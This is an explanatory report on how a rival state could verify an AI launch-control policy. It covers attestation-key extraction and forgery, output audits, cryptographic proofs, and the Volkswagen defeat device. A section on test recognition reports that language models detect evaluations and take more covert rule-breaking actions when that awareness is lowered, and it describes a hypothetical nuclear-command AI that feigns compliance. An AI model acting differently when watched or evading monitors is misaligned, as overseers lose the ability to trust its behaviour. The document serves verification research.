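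SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Intel processors. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the equipment for the TEE.fail attack can be built from parts sold in ordinary shops for less than $1,000. The Ritual engineer also puts the cost of WireTap's equipment below $1,000.

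The TEE.fail team could forge attestation reports with the keys they extracted. They filled one report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check still gave it the highest trust rating. The keys also let them defeat NVIDIA's attestation and run AI workloads with no protection.

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are outside their products' threat model, meaning the attacks a product is supposed to withstand. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that there will be no fix. Intel, responding to the two earlier findings, advised anyone relying on a platform to understand how well it is physically protected.

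Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. In the makers' defence, Intel had disclosed in 2021 that physical attacks were out of scope. But many buyers evidently expected more, and Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes an Ars Technica article that counts defence contractors among the users. B doesn't need to settle this dispute, because A's engineers have physical access to every launcher every day, and a product that excludes physical attacks doesn't address B's main worry.

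### Why one extracted key matters so much

When B checks a signature, it learns only that the signer held the key. If A has a copy of the key, it can write the published policy's hash into a report, add the random number that B has just sent, and sign. The report then passes all of B's checks, and B can't tell it from a genuine one because both would contain the same values.

Sending more challenges wouldn't make B more likely to catch a swap, because every answer would be correct. B's chance of catching one then depends entirely on its other checks, such as dismantling launcher computers, and the more of them B dismantles, the more likely it is to find a doctored one.

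The theft also makes older evidence unreliable, because B can't tell when A extracted the key. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key if somebody reports the theft, but A won't. Requiring up-to-date firmware may not work either. On the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, researchers extracted the root secret using software alone. According to Asad and colleagues, this was enough to forge reports claiming any firmware version, including a patched one.

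If B accepts a report from any genuine chip of the right model, A can buy a spare chip, extract its key in a laboratory and use that key to sign false reports for all 1,000 launchers. B can prevent this by recording the unique ID of the chip in each launcher and checking it against the ID in the report or the manufacturer's certificate. A would then need 40 keys to swap the policy at 40 launchers. B should also refuse AMD's alternative keys, because their certificates leave out the chip's ID.

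### Fixes and later findings

A full repair would require chipmakers to redesign part of the processor, and Sakurai considers waiting for that "not realistic as of 2026". Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel lists both as affected by TEE.fail.

AMD has begun to defend against some physical attacks. Its newer firmware checks for one earlier type at startup and records in the attestation report that the check was completed. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described another vulnerability that requires physical access to exploit. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model, but this time issued fixes, which it called "defense-in-depth". B should insist on these fixes, though they don't cover TEE.fail.

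Tom's Hardware covered research from ETH Zurich in 2026 in which a malicious cloud operator could forge AMD attestation reports without physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for several series of server processors.

The industry's other response has been to check who manages the machine. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs a certificate for the ID of every chip it manages. A customer can then confirm that a report came from a machine in, for example, a bank's guarded data centre. This step adds about five milliseconds to the check. Intel has proposed a similar certificate for its own chips.

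Sakurai's threat model assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines. At the launchers, State A owns the computers and can reach them. The certificate would prove only that a computer belongs to A, which B already knows. B could still use certificates if it signed them itself, only for chips its engineers had inspected, and cancelled one whenever a seal looked tampered with.

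### What the chips would have to guarantee

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues say that a rival state can rely on AI chips only if the chips have secure boot that the host can't secretly disable and a private key that the host can't read or overwrite without leaving evidence. Unless the chips can prevent tampering, the monitor must inspect a random sample for signs of it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would help but isn't strictly necessary.

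Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips, or the next generation, will meet this standard. By Intel's count, researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's TEEs and roots of trust in 2024. Specialists told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Security features can also slow a chip down, so companies have a commercial reason to skimp on them.

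A flaw in finished hardware is usually permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips in large data centres, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. At the same price, one new chip for each of the 1,000 launchers would cost $30 million, which is little for a state that already owns 1,000 missiles. It would be harder to find a replacement that B has reason to trust.

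Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider TEEs as a way for countries to test each other's models, but warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They also discuss chips that report their own location, which a host could fake with an extracted key. They remain fairly hopeful because they think inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

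### Making a chip that both states can trust

A and B could have the chip for their circuit board made on a production line that both inspect. They would agree on every layer of the design and send engineers to watch the manufacturing. Afterwards they would pick the chips for the launchers at random, so a worker who wanted to tamper with only A's chips wouldn't know which ones those were.

The two states could also use this stage to guard against a manufacturer being compelled to hand over signing keys. Each chip would generate its own signing key after the random draw, with engineers from both sides present, and both states would sign the key's certificate. If the chip's design has no backdoor, the manufacturer never has a copy of the key.

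Watching a production line won't reveal a few extra transistors, so B also needs to look inside some of the chips. In destructive imaging, engineers strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One group made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another found 37 of them in the pictures. The three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres.

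This is more encouraging for the board, which could use a chip with larger features, than for AI accelerators, whose circuits are much finer. Baker and colleagues still list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its design code as an open research problem. Imaging also destroys the chip, so B can examine only a sample, with the same odds as for the warhead instruments. Even a perfect match shows only that the factory followed the design, so it would not reveal a trick hidden in the design itself.

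A more ambitious effort, the Trustless TEE Initiative, aims to build open hardware that doesn't depend on trust in Intel, AMD or a cloud company. Its signing chip would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual engineer describes the signing chip as a four-year programme and says the full TEE planned to follow it still needs a feasibility study.

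### Two roots of trust from rival makers

B could instead demand two signatures on every report, one from a chip made under A's control and one from a chip made under B's, much as Apple does for its service on Google's machines. This also gives A some protection, because B could otherwise build a chip that falsely reports a violation. If the two chips give different results, both states know something is wrong, but not which result is false.

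The chips must also fail independently. TEE.fail affected Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, even though they are rivals. NVIDIA's attestation relied on the Intel or AMD processor in the same server, so breaking the processor's protection also undermined NVIDIA's. B's two chips should therefore use different technology, and neither chip's attestation should depend on the other.

An off-the-shelf Trusted Platform Module is an obvious candidate for the extra chip, but it can also fail. TechSpot reports two AMD flaws from 2026 that could let a user with privileged access falsify the module's attestation keys, and A has that access on every launcher. Such modules are also slow. Sakurai cites measurements of 300 to 550 milliseconds for a signed report, and A might object to a half-second delay if the launchers have to fire before incoming missiles land.

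A's larger objection would be to having B's chip inside its weapons. If the board needs both signatures before it passes on an order to fire, B's chip could block the order during an attack by B by withholding its signature. The board could instead let the order through and alert B, but the alert might not arrive until about when the missiles do. The two states would have to decide which failure they fear more. B's chip needn't expose A's policy, though, because it can sign the hash without seeing the files.

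### Sealing the machine

An enclosure makes tampering harder or at least visible. If A opens a tamper-evident one, B finds out only when its inspectors look. Suppose they visit each launcher about once a year, at random times. If A opens 40 enclosures one week before attacking, B has about a 54% chance of visiting at least one of them before the attack. That is just enough to deter A under the usual payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but far below the 98% that B needs if a first strike would settle the war. B's chances are worse if A can open an enclosure without leaving a trace, as Vavrek and colleagues assume a state could.

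A tamper-responding enclosure would serve B better, because it erases the signing key if somebody breaks in. The launcher then fails the next challenge, which B might send within minutes. But a hard knock or a faulty sensor could also erase the key. If each launcher had a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, the 1,000 launchers would have about ten a year. Each false alarm would require a joint visit to install a new key, and B would have to decide whether the erasure was an accident.

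Banks already protect valuable keys with hardware security modules, dedicated devices that in some cases erase their keys when opened. Many of the specialists Baker and colleagues interviewed wanted AI chips to include similar hardware. But one of them said that security researchers had broken every such module they had got hold of. A would have years to break one.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

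A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, places a separate secure processor beside the AI chip to monitor it, so B would no longer have to rely on the chip's own reports. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, this processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the work the host has declared, and control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. An enclosure protects the equipment and could destroy the AI chip if it detects tampering.

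At a launcher, the secure processor could check at random moments that the policy in the AI chip's memory matches the agreed hash. This would complement the blocking program on A and B's board, which checks only whether an order to fire meets the agreed conditions. A would probably insist on an enclosure that erases a key when it detects tampering, because if it destroyed the AI chip instead, a false alarm could disable a launcher until A replaced the chip.

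The main advantage is that the secure processor can be slow and simple. Baker and colleagues point out that when one chip both runs and verifies the AI, any security improvement may delay or change the whole chip. Engineers can design a separate device for security alone, and both states can inspect it. To keep the device from spying for B, A could limit how much data it sends out and scan every unit for additions. Engineers from both sides could also take apart a random sample.

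Some versions of these devices could be fitted to existing AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then retrofitted, but they give no cost. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need new hardware around the AI chip. They also think the devices need substantial further research, including deliberate attempts to break them, before they will be hard to circumvent. B should want its own laboratories to make those attempts before any device is installed in a launcher.

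## Checking the outputs: recomputation and cryptographic proofs

If State A extracts the signing key from a launcher's chip, it can forge any attestation report the chip could have sent. State B could depend less on the chips by checking their outputs. A's policy is a calculation, so anyone with the same policy and inputs can recompute what the output should have been.

Customers of AI companies have a similar problem. They pay for a particular language model but get back only text, so a provider could save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models and that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. In some cases, an audit of three of these services found evidence consistent with false claims about which model was being used.

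### What customers can learn from the replies

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to catch such a swap. They focused on quantized models, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory but behave much like the original.

Most tests that used only text did badly. Classifiers trained in earlier research could tell different models apart by their writing with about 98% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for a model and its quantized copy. Asking the model its name didn't help, because models can rarely report their own size or precision correctly and a provider can instruct one to give a false name. Both versions scored nearly the same on standard exams, and a provider could recognise exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

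A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) did better when the provider used the quantized version for every reply. It checks whether two sets of replies differ by more than they would if they had been shuffled together and divided at random. With larger models, it could often detect the swap. When the provider used the quantized version for only 20% of replies, the test caught it about 5% of the time, which was also its false-alarm rate.

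Output probabilities gave a much stronger signal. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a 93% chance of being the next word and the quantized copy gives it 91%. Both will usually print "Paris", so a customer would need many replies to notice the difference from the text alone, but could see it immediately in the probabilities. But different chips and software also shift these numbers slightly, and a provider can refuse to supply them. Several large providers did not offer them in March 2025.

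Later tests extract more information from the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for the different settings that honest providers use. A changed setting makes all the replies somewhat more or less probable under the claimed model, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model, adjusts for the overall shift and counts the replies that still look odd. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, the test used 200 requests and detected substitution at least 69% of the time when 10% of replies came from a substitute model. In the two settings where the researchers compared the methods, the MMD test caught no substitution once they had adjusted it to tolerate differences between honest providers. But in one of the 16 settings, API-TAIL never detected the substitute, an older release of the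 same model, even with 400 requests.

Other audits check more than the text of the answer. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by the software tools it chooses, and detected the swap in all 630 pairs of models tested. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that an honest provider might change those choices just by editing its system prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, hide a secret statistical pattern in the reasoning summary that a model shows with its answer. They note that if separate systems write the summary and the answer, the pattern verifies only the summary. Similarly, A could use the published policy to write the explanation and another policy to give the order.

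These tests suit a customer who wants to know whether a provider cheats regularly, but B needs to know whether one particular order came from the published policy.

### Rerunning a random sample

In recomputation, B runs the disclosed policy again on recorded inputs. For the launchers, it could work like this:

1. Whenever the policy makes a decision, the launcher's computer records the inputs, settings, random seed and output, and sends B a hash of the record, which commits A to it.
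2. Once the hashes have arrived, B picks 1% of the records at random.
3. A produces those records, and B confirms that they match the hashes.
4. B reruns the policy on its own machine and compares the outputs.

The records would show B what A's radars can see, so A would want the rerun to happen at its own site and reveal only whether the outputs matched. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built something similar for companies that keep their weights secret. The provider commits to the values that pass between blocks of the network's layers, and a TEE on the provider's side reruns only the blocks the customer selects. Their design assumes that nobody breaks into the TEE. B couldn't assume this if A owned the TEE, so B would have to bring its own machine and leave it behind afterwards.

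B also has to decide what counts as a match, because computers running the same model can round differently. *DiFR* reduces these mismatches by having both sides use the same random seed. A language model commonly chooses its next token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, host and monitor add the same noise, and over 98% of their tokens match. Where they differ, the monitor measures how far the total for the host's token falls below the total for its own choice. It compares the average shortfall with a threshold set from runs on trusted hardware. Over 300 tokens, this almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a copy quantized to 4 bits. Checking is also more efficient than generating, because the monitor can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once.

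A single token is usually too little evidence of which model produced it, and a launcher's whole answer may be one token. Suppose the disclosed policy scores "hold" at 5.00 and "fire" at 4.98, and B tolerates differences of up to 0.05. A could fire and attribute the mismatch to rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a way to remove that excuse. If the host reports the batch size and its hardware and software details, a monitor can predict the exact output, even on a different generation of NVIDIA chip. The experiments covered four types of chip and didn't need the slower arithmetic routines that other methods use. B could then treat any difference as a failure.

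*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out that a rerun can check only whether the output is consistent with the recorded inputs, not whether those inputs were real.

### How many false outputs a sample would catch

Let p be the share of outputs that B reruns, and k the number that A has falsified. Each false output escapes with probability 1 − p. If B chooses each output independently, all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. B therefore catches at least one with probability

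1 − (1 − p)^k.

If B reruns 1% of outputs and A has falsified 300, B's chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 40 false outputs the chance is 33%, and with one it is 1%. The total number of outputs affects how much work B has to do, but not its chance of success.

The formula holds only if a rerun always exposes a false output. If a loose tolerance lets half of the false outputs pass, B has to replace p with p/2, and its chance of catching at least one of 300 falls from 95% to 78%.

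Random sampling works well against a company that swaps models to save money, because the company has to swap them thousands of times to save enough, whereas A may need only one false order. B's chance of catching a single false output is p, the share of outputs it reruns. To reach the 98% it needs when a first strike would settle the war, B would have to rerun 98% of the launchers' decisions. A false salvo from all 1,000 launchers would almost certainly show up in a 1% sample, but B would find it only after the missiles had landed.

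Orders to fire should be very rare, so B could rerun all of them and only 1% of the decisions not to fire. The rerun would still come too late to stop a launch unless the board that A and B designed together delayed each order until the rerun had finished. For a small policy, the rerun might take a fraction of a second. A would again object that B could block its missiles during an attack.

### Opening a few intermediate values

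Even when B reruns only a sample, it needs a machine powerful enough to run the whole policy. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, let a monitor check a small part of the calculation instead. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each value in a layer is a weighted sum of values in the layer before, passed through a simple function. Their protocol uses this structure:

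1. The host publishes the root of a hash tree covering the weights.
2. After each run, it commits in the same way to every intermediate value.
3. The monitor picks one output value at random. The host reveals that value, the values that fed into it and the weights connecting them, with proof that they belong under the agreed roots.
4. The monitor redoes that one sum. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 1, for example, the sum must be 11.
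5. The monitor then picks one of the input values at random and checks how the host computed it, and so on back to the original input.

Following a path works better than checking scattered values. In comparisons of different models, the discrepancies appeared mostly in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. The original input is also the only part of the calculation the host can't change.

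Producing the evidence takes milliseconds because the host only has to hash some values and reveal a few. The full cryptographic proofs that the researchers used for comparison take minutes. The method isn't zero-knowledge, so each check reveals a little of the model.

Anchuri and colleagues show that, under two conditions, the method has "other-model soundness". This means that if the host runs a different model and gets a substantially different output, the check will fail except with a small probability. The conditions are that models with very different outputs also have very different intermediate values, and that the random path is likely to reveal the difference. Experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B supported both conditions.

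Full soundness would also require catching a host that makes up intermediate values instead of honestly running another model. Anchuri and colleagues leave this as an open problem for language models. They think their analysis extends to models with only two possible outputs, which could include a policy that chooses between "hold" and "fire". That seems too optimistic for the launchers, because A could run the genuine policy and then falsify one value in the second-to-last layer by enough to turn "hold" into "fire". The final sum would be correct for the false value, and if that layer had 4,000 values, a random path would land on the false one only once in 4,000 tries. Anchuri and colleagues tried several natural attacks, which all failed, but a state could spend years looking for a better one.

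### Proving the whole calculation

A full cryptographic proof covers every step. If it is also zero-knowledge, A can prove that an order follows from the committed weights without revealing them. The methods differ in detail, but many have this outline:

1. A rewrites the policy to use only whole numbers, because the proof relies on exact equations and ordinary AI arithmetic rounds. It then commits to the weights.
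2. For each decision, A runs the policy and commits to the intermediate values. A set of equations links these values, and all the equations hold only if every step was correct.
3. A combines the equations into a few polynomials and shows that they have the right values at random points. A can't choose the points, because a hash of its own commitments determines them.
4. To hide the weights, A mixes in random numbers that don't affect the result of the check.

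Checking random points works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is 1,000 and there are 2¹²⁴ possible points, the chance that a false polynomial passes one check is at most 1,000/2¹²⁴, or about one in 2 × 10³⁴.

B can check such a proof on its own computer, no matter whose chip did the calculation. A stolen signing key wouldn't help A fake one.

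Until recently, these proofs took far too long for large models. In late 2025, *DiFR* repeated an earlier estimate that a system called zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a larger model in a minute and a half on one graphics processor. This comparison exaggerates the progress because the 18-day estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Solberg puts the actual speedup at 40 to 64 times per weight and token.

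| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

FlashProve comes from Anthropic, and the figures given for it here come from Solberg, who developed a competing system. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which makes the proof easier than the model's total size suggests. Speed also depends heavily on the software and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor.

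Proving a reply with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it, though at public prices, proving 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Each proof also reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret set of weights.

FlashProve avoids the leak, but according to Solberg it can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests before its protection runs out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit. That design needs about 32 to 64 bytes of storage per weight, or 3.2 to 6.4 gigabytes for a launcher policy with 100 million weights.

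By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's most likely next one, and doesn't check random sampling. This is a serious gap for a chatbot, but the default check could suit a launcher that answers with a single token and always picks the most likely one.

A would have to install the whole-number version of its policy, because the proof doesn't cover the original. The two can differ noticeably. In one test, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. B's engineers would therefore have to study and test the whole-number version.

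If the joint board required a valid proof before relaying any order to fire, A couldn't use a different policy, even on a chip it had altered. The board would need a much more powerful processor than a 6502 to check the proof, and A would have to accept the delay. Without the board, A could still prove one computer's answers and command the missiles from another, as it could with attestation.

### Recorders on the wires

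B could guard against that by making its own record of what enters and leaves the launcher's computer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other two are "off-chip", meaning they use separate devices. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that a monitor can look for work the host hasn't declared. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The monitor reruns part of the declared work and checks whether the declared work as a whole accounts for the power used.

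As with FlexHEG processors, states could fit some versions of these devices to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues think the devices need much more research before they will be hard to get around. Researchers have yet to solve the problem of confirming from a group of chips' traffic that the chips ran only the declared work. The study by Baker and colleagues deals with thousands of chips working for months. A launcher's computer is much smaller, and a power meter is unlikely to reveal a hidden program of a few thousand bytes.

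At a launcher, a tap could start with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts some of the light in a fibre-optic cable. B's recorder would receive a copy of all the traffic, hash it and send B only the hashes. A would put its own splitter on the recorder's outgoing cable to confirm that only the correct hashes were leaving. When B chose a stretch of traffic to check, A would load the stored data into two machines, one supplied by each state, in a closed room at the base. Both machines would rerun the policy, and B would learn the result only if both produced the same one.

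Proponents say this removes the need for chips that both states trust, because B trusts its own recorder, A checks everything the recorder sends, and both can inspect the glass. The proponents seem to be right about traffic that goes through the tap. A would also find it hard to hide a signal in the launcher's outgoing messages if every byte had to match an exact rerun.

But A could bypass B's recorder by hiding a radio receiver in the launcher's computer or sending a signal through the power cable. A timer inside the computer could even start the attack without any message. B would do better to put a recorder on the last cable before the missile, because any order to fire would have to pass through it, whatever triggered the order. A false order would then appear in the record with no matching decision by the policy. To avoid this recorder, A would have to run another cable to the missile.

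To rule that out, B would have to inspect the wiring, block radio signals, filter the power supply and make sure nobody changed anything afterwards. The proponents accept that their system needs physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards. This may be practical at a data centre with one fence and a few entrances, but it would be much harder at 1,000 launch sites that A's own soldiers guard, where the launchers may need radio links to receive warnings.

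The recorder would also be at A's base. B could build it in its own factory and make it far simpler than an AI chip, so B would no longer have to worry about a compromised supplier. But A's engineers could still try to extract the recorder's signing key and send B hashes of traffic that never existed. B would need to guard the recorder too, or at least be able to tell if someone had opened it.

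## Inputs and settings: the Volkswagen emissions software

State B can check a launcher's program and its arithmetic and still not know whether State A has falsified the input. Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much a check can miss when it covers only one situation.

### The same software in the laboratory and on the road

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies new cars partly on the results of a published driving test, run on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing this test and turned its pollution controls fully on only then. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health.

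Carmakers also had to describe every device that changed how the pollution controls worked. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its staff had explained the technology to regulators in detail but left out this function. The laboratory test could not reveal the omission.

Researchers discovered the problem partly by luck. According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the tests, the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions. Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. In the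 laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.04. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both as Volkswagens.

Even a road test could have missed the excess emissions. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, one of the two cars emitted about six times the limit on average, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour. Thompson and colleagues cautioned against generalizing from three cars.

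Volkswagen then spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. It distributed a software update that it described as an improvement, but the update also made the software better at recognising tests. Its engineers confessed on September 3, 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* adds that the company had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable instrument that had exposed it.

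Remote attestation would not have caught Volkswagen, because each car would have reported the same hash in the laboratory and on the road. Researchers found the cheat by examining the software itself. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes a tool they built that searched 926 copies of engine software and flagged 406 as containing a possible "defeat device", the legal term for this kind of cheat. They got the copies from Volkswagen's own maintenance website and from car enthusiasts' forums, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017). B's engineers could search A's ordinary code in a similar way, but they could not rely on finding a hidden trigger in a neural network's weights.

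B also has no real equivalent of the road test, because the launchers should never fire in peacetime. The closest substitute is for B to compare its patrol planes' flight records with the tracks that A's launchers logged. If a plane was 80 kilometres from the coast and the log has it at 30, a sensor is faulty or somebody has altered the data. A would object that B could learn from these comparisons how well A's radars work. The comparisons also wouldn't rule out later forgery, since A could supply true data for years and falsify only the track that starts the war.

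### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, but language models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

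Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models took fewer of these actions when the researchers raised their awareness of being tested, and more when the researchers lowered it. That autumn, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some cases misbehaved more often when the company's researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests. The International AI Safety Report warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

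Fujimoto and Benz worry about a military version of this, in which an AI in a nuclear command system appears to follow every launch protocol while its reasoning favours a first strike. Their case is hypothetical, and the experiments above used language models in written scenarios. A small network that only classifies radar tracks probably has no concept of a test, but it could still respond differently to B's test data if that data lacked, for example, the background noise of a real radar.

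B could reduce this risk by building its tests from recordings of real tracks and running them on the launchers themselves. Engineers would have to disconnect the missile first, because it isn't safe to feed a simulated attack to a live launcher. If the launcher's computer can detect the disconnection, the policy can use it to reliably distinguish tests from real operation. The circuit board that A and B designed together should therefore block the launch order after it leaves the computer and send nothing back.

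### An honest policy in a false situation

The Volkswagen cheat was part of the software, but A can cheat without hiding anything in its policy. If A makes it appear that B has attacked, the published policy will fire. Attestation identifies the program, but A still controls almost everything the program responds to.

A could start with the sensor feeds and insert a forged track into the cable between a radar and the launcher's computer. Something similar happened by accident in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack, but officers checked the sensors and found that they had detected nothing.

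If A controlled the friend-or-foe database, it wouldn't need to forge a track. It could enter the radar signature of one of its own old missiles as B's, then fire that missile at an empty beach on its own territory. The sensors would correctly report an impact, so even the blocking program, which waits for two sensors to confirm an impact on A's territory, would let the order through. Historians generally think the Soviet Union staged an attack on itself in November 1939, when it accused Finland of shelling the Soviet village of Mainila and invaded four days later.

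The clock and location can matter just as much. If a ceasefire ends at midnight, A can end it early by moving the clock forward. Or suppose B test-fires a missile that lands 30 kilometres off A's coast, outside A's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres. If A shifts the map in the launchers' computers by 10 kilometres, the policy places the impact 20 kilometres from the coast and treats it as an attack.

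A can also lower the threshold at which a track counts as an attack, or widen the rules of engagement, which define when forces may shoot. American forces, for example, may defend themselves against demonstrated hostile intent as well as hostile acts. Under a similar rule, A's launchers could shoot before B's did, and A could claim to have kept its promise.

If the policy is a language model, A can change the prompt or adjust the model's answers as it produces them. The model gives each possible word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Other software can add to a score before this conversion, and adding an amount *a* multiplies the word's odds by *e*ᵃ. If the policy gives "hold" a 98% chance and "fire" 2%, adding 4 to the score for "fire" multiplies its odds by about 55 and raises its chance to about 53%, without changing the hash of the weights.

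Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, warns that companies could use such adjustments to make a hosted chatbot favour a sponsor or a political view without telling users. Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider does this, though providers can already use the same kind of adjustment to watermark text. Prompt changes have altered a hosted chatbot's behaviour more than once. In May 2025, two months before its "MechaHitler" posts, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt.

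Camargo also proves that adjusting one model's scores can give it the same output probabilities as a second model, provided the first gives at least some chance to every word the second could produce. An outsider who sees only the outputs therefore can't tell whether a bias comes from the weights or from the software around them. B, unlike the outsider, can rerun the published policy and see that the answers differ, but it would still have to find out which part A had changed.

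Finally, A chooses when to switch the system on. It could leave the launchers off while its navy provokes B into shooting, then turn them on. The policy would receive only true reports of B's fire, but it would retaliate because it would have no record of the provocation.

### What signed sensor data can show

The two states could put a signing chip in each radar to stop A from inserting forged tracks. The chip would sign every reading together with the time and a serial number. The joint board would reject any reading with an invalid signature, an old time or a repeated number. This would prevent A from altering a reading on its way to the launcher or replaying a recording of an earlier attack.

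Arms control engineers worked on this problem during the Cold War, when the United States wanted to place seismometers on Soviet soil to detect underground nuclear tests. The Americans needed to know that nobody had altered the data, and the Soviets needed to read everything the instruments sent, in case the Americans were also using them to spy. Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia realised that digital signatures could meet both needs, because the host can read a signed message but can't forge one.

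A signature shows which device produced a reading and that nobody has changed the reading since, but not that the reading is true. A could leave the radar's chip alone and put a transmitter in front of the antenna. Radar measures distance by timing an echo, and jamming equipment can record a pulse and send it back late. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance, so A could make a nonexistent missile seem to approach by steadily shortening the delay. The radar would still attach a valid signature to each false reading.

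Camera makers have had similar trouble with signed photographs. Nikon suspended its authentication service in September 2025 after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera hadn't taken.

Sensors can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983 because its satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and declared it a false alarm. If the satellite data had been signed, the signature would have been valid, and a policy of acting on every validly signed warning would have led the Soviets to fire.

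### Second sensors and their owners

A second sensor of a different type protects well against accidental errors. Suppose a radar and an infrared camera each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days. But if A controls both sensors, it can make both give false readings on the same day, and the calculation no longer applies.

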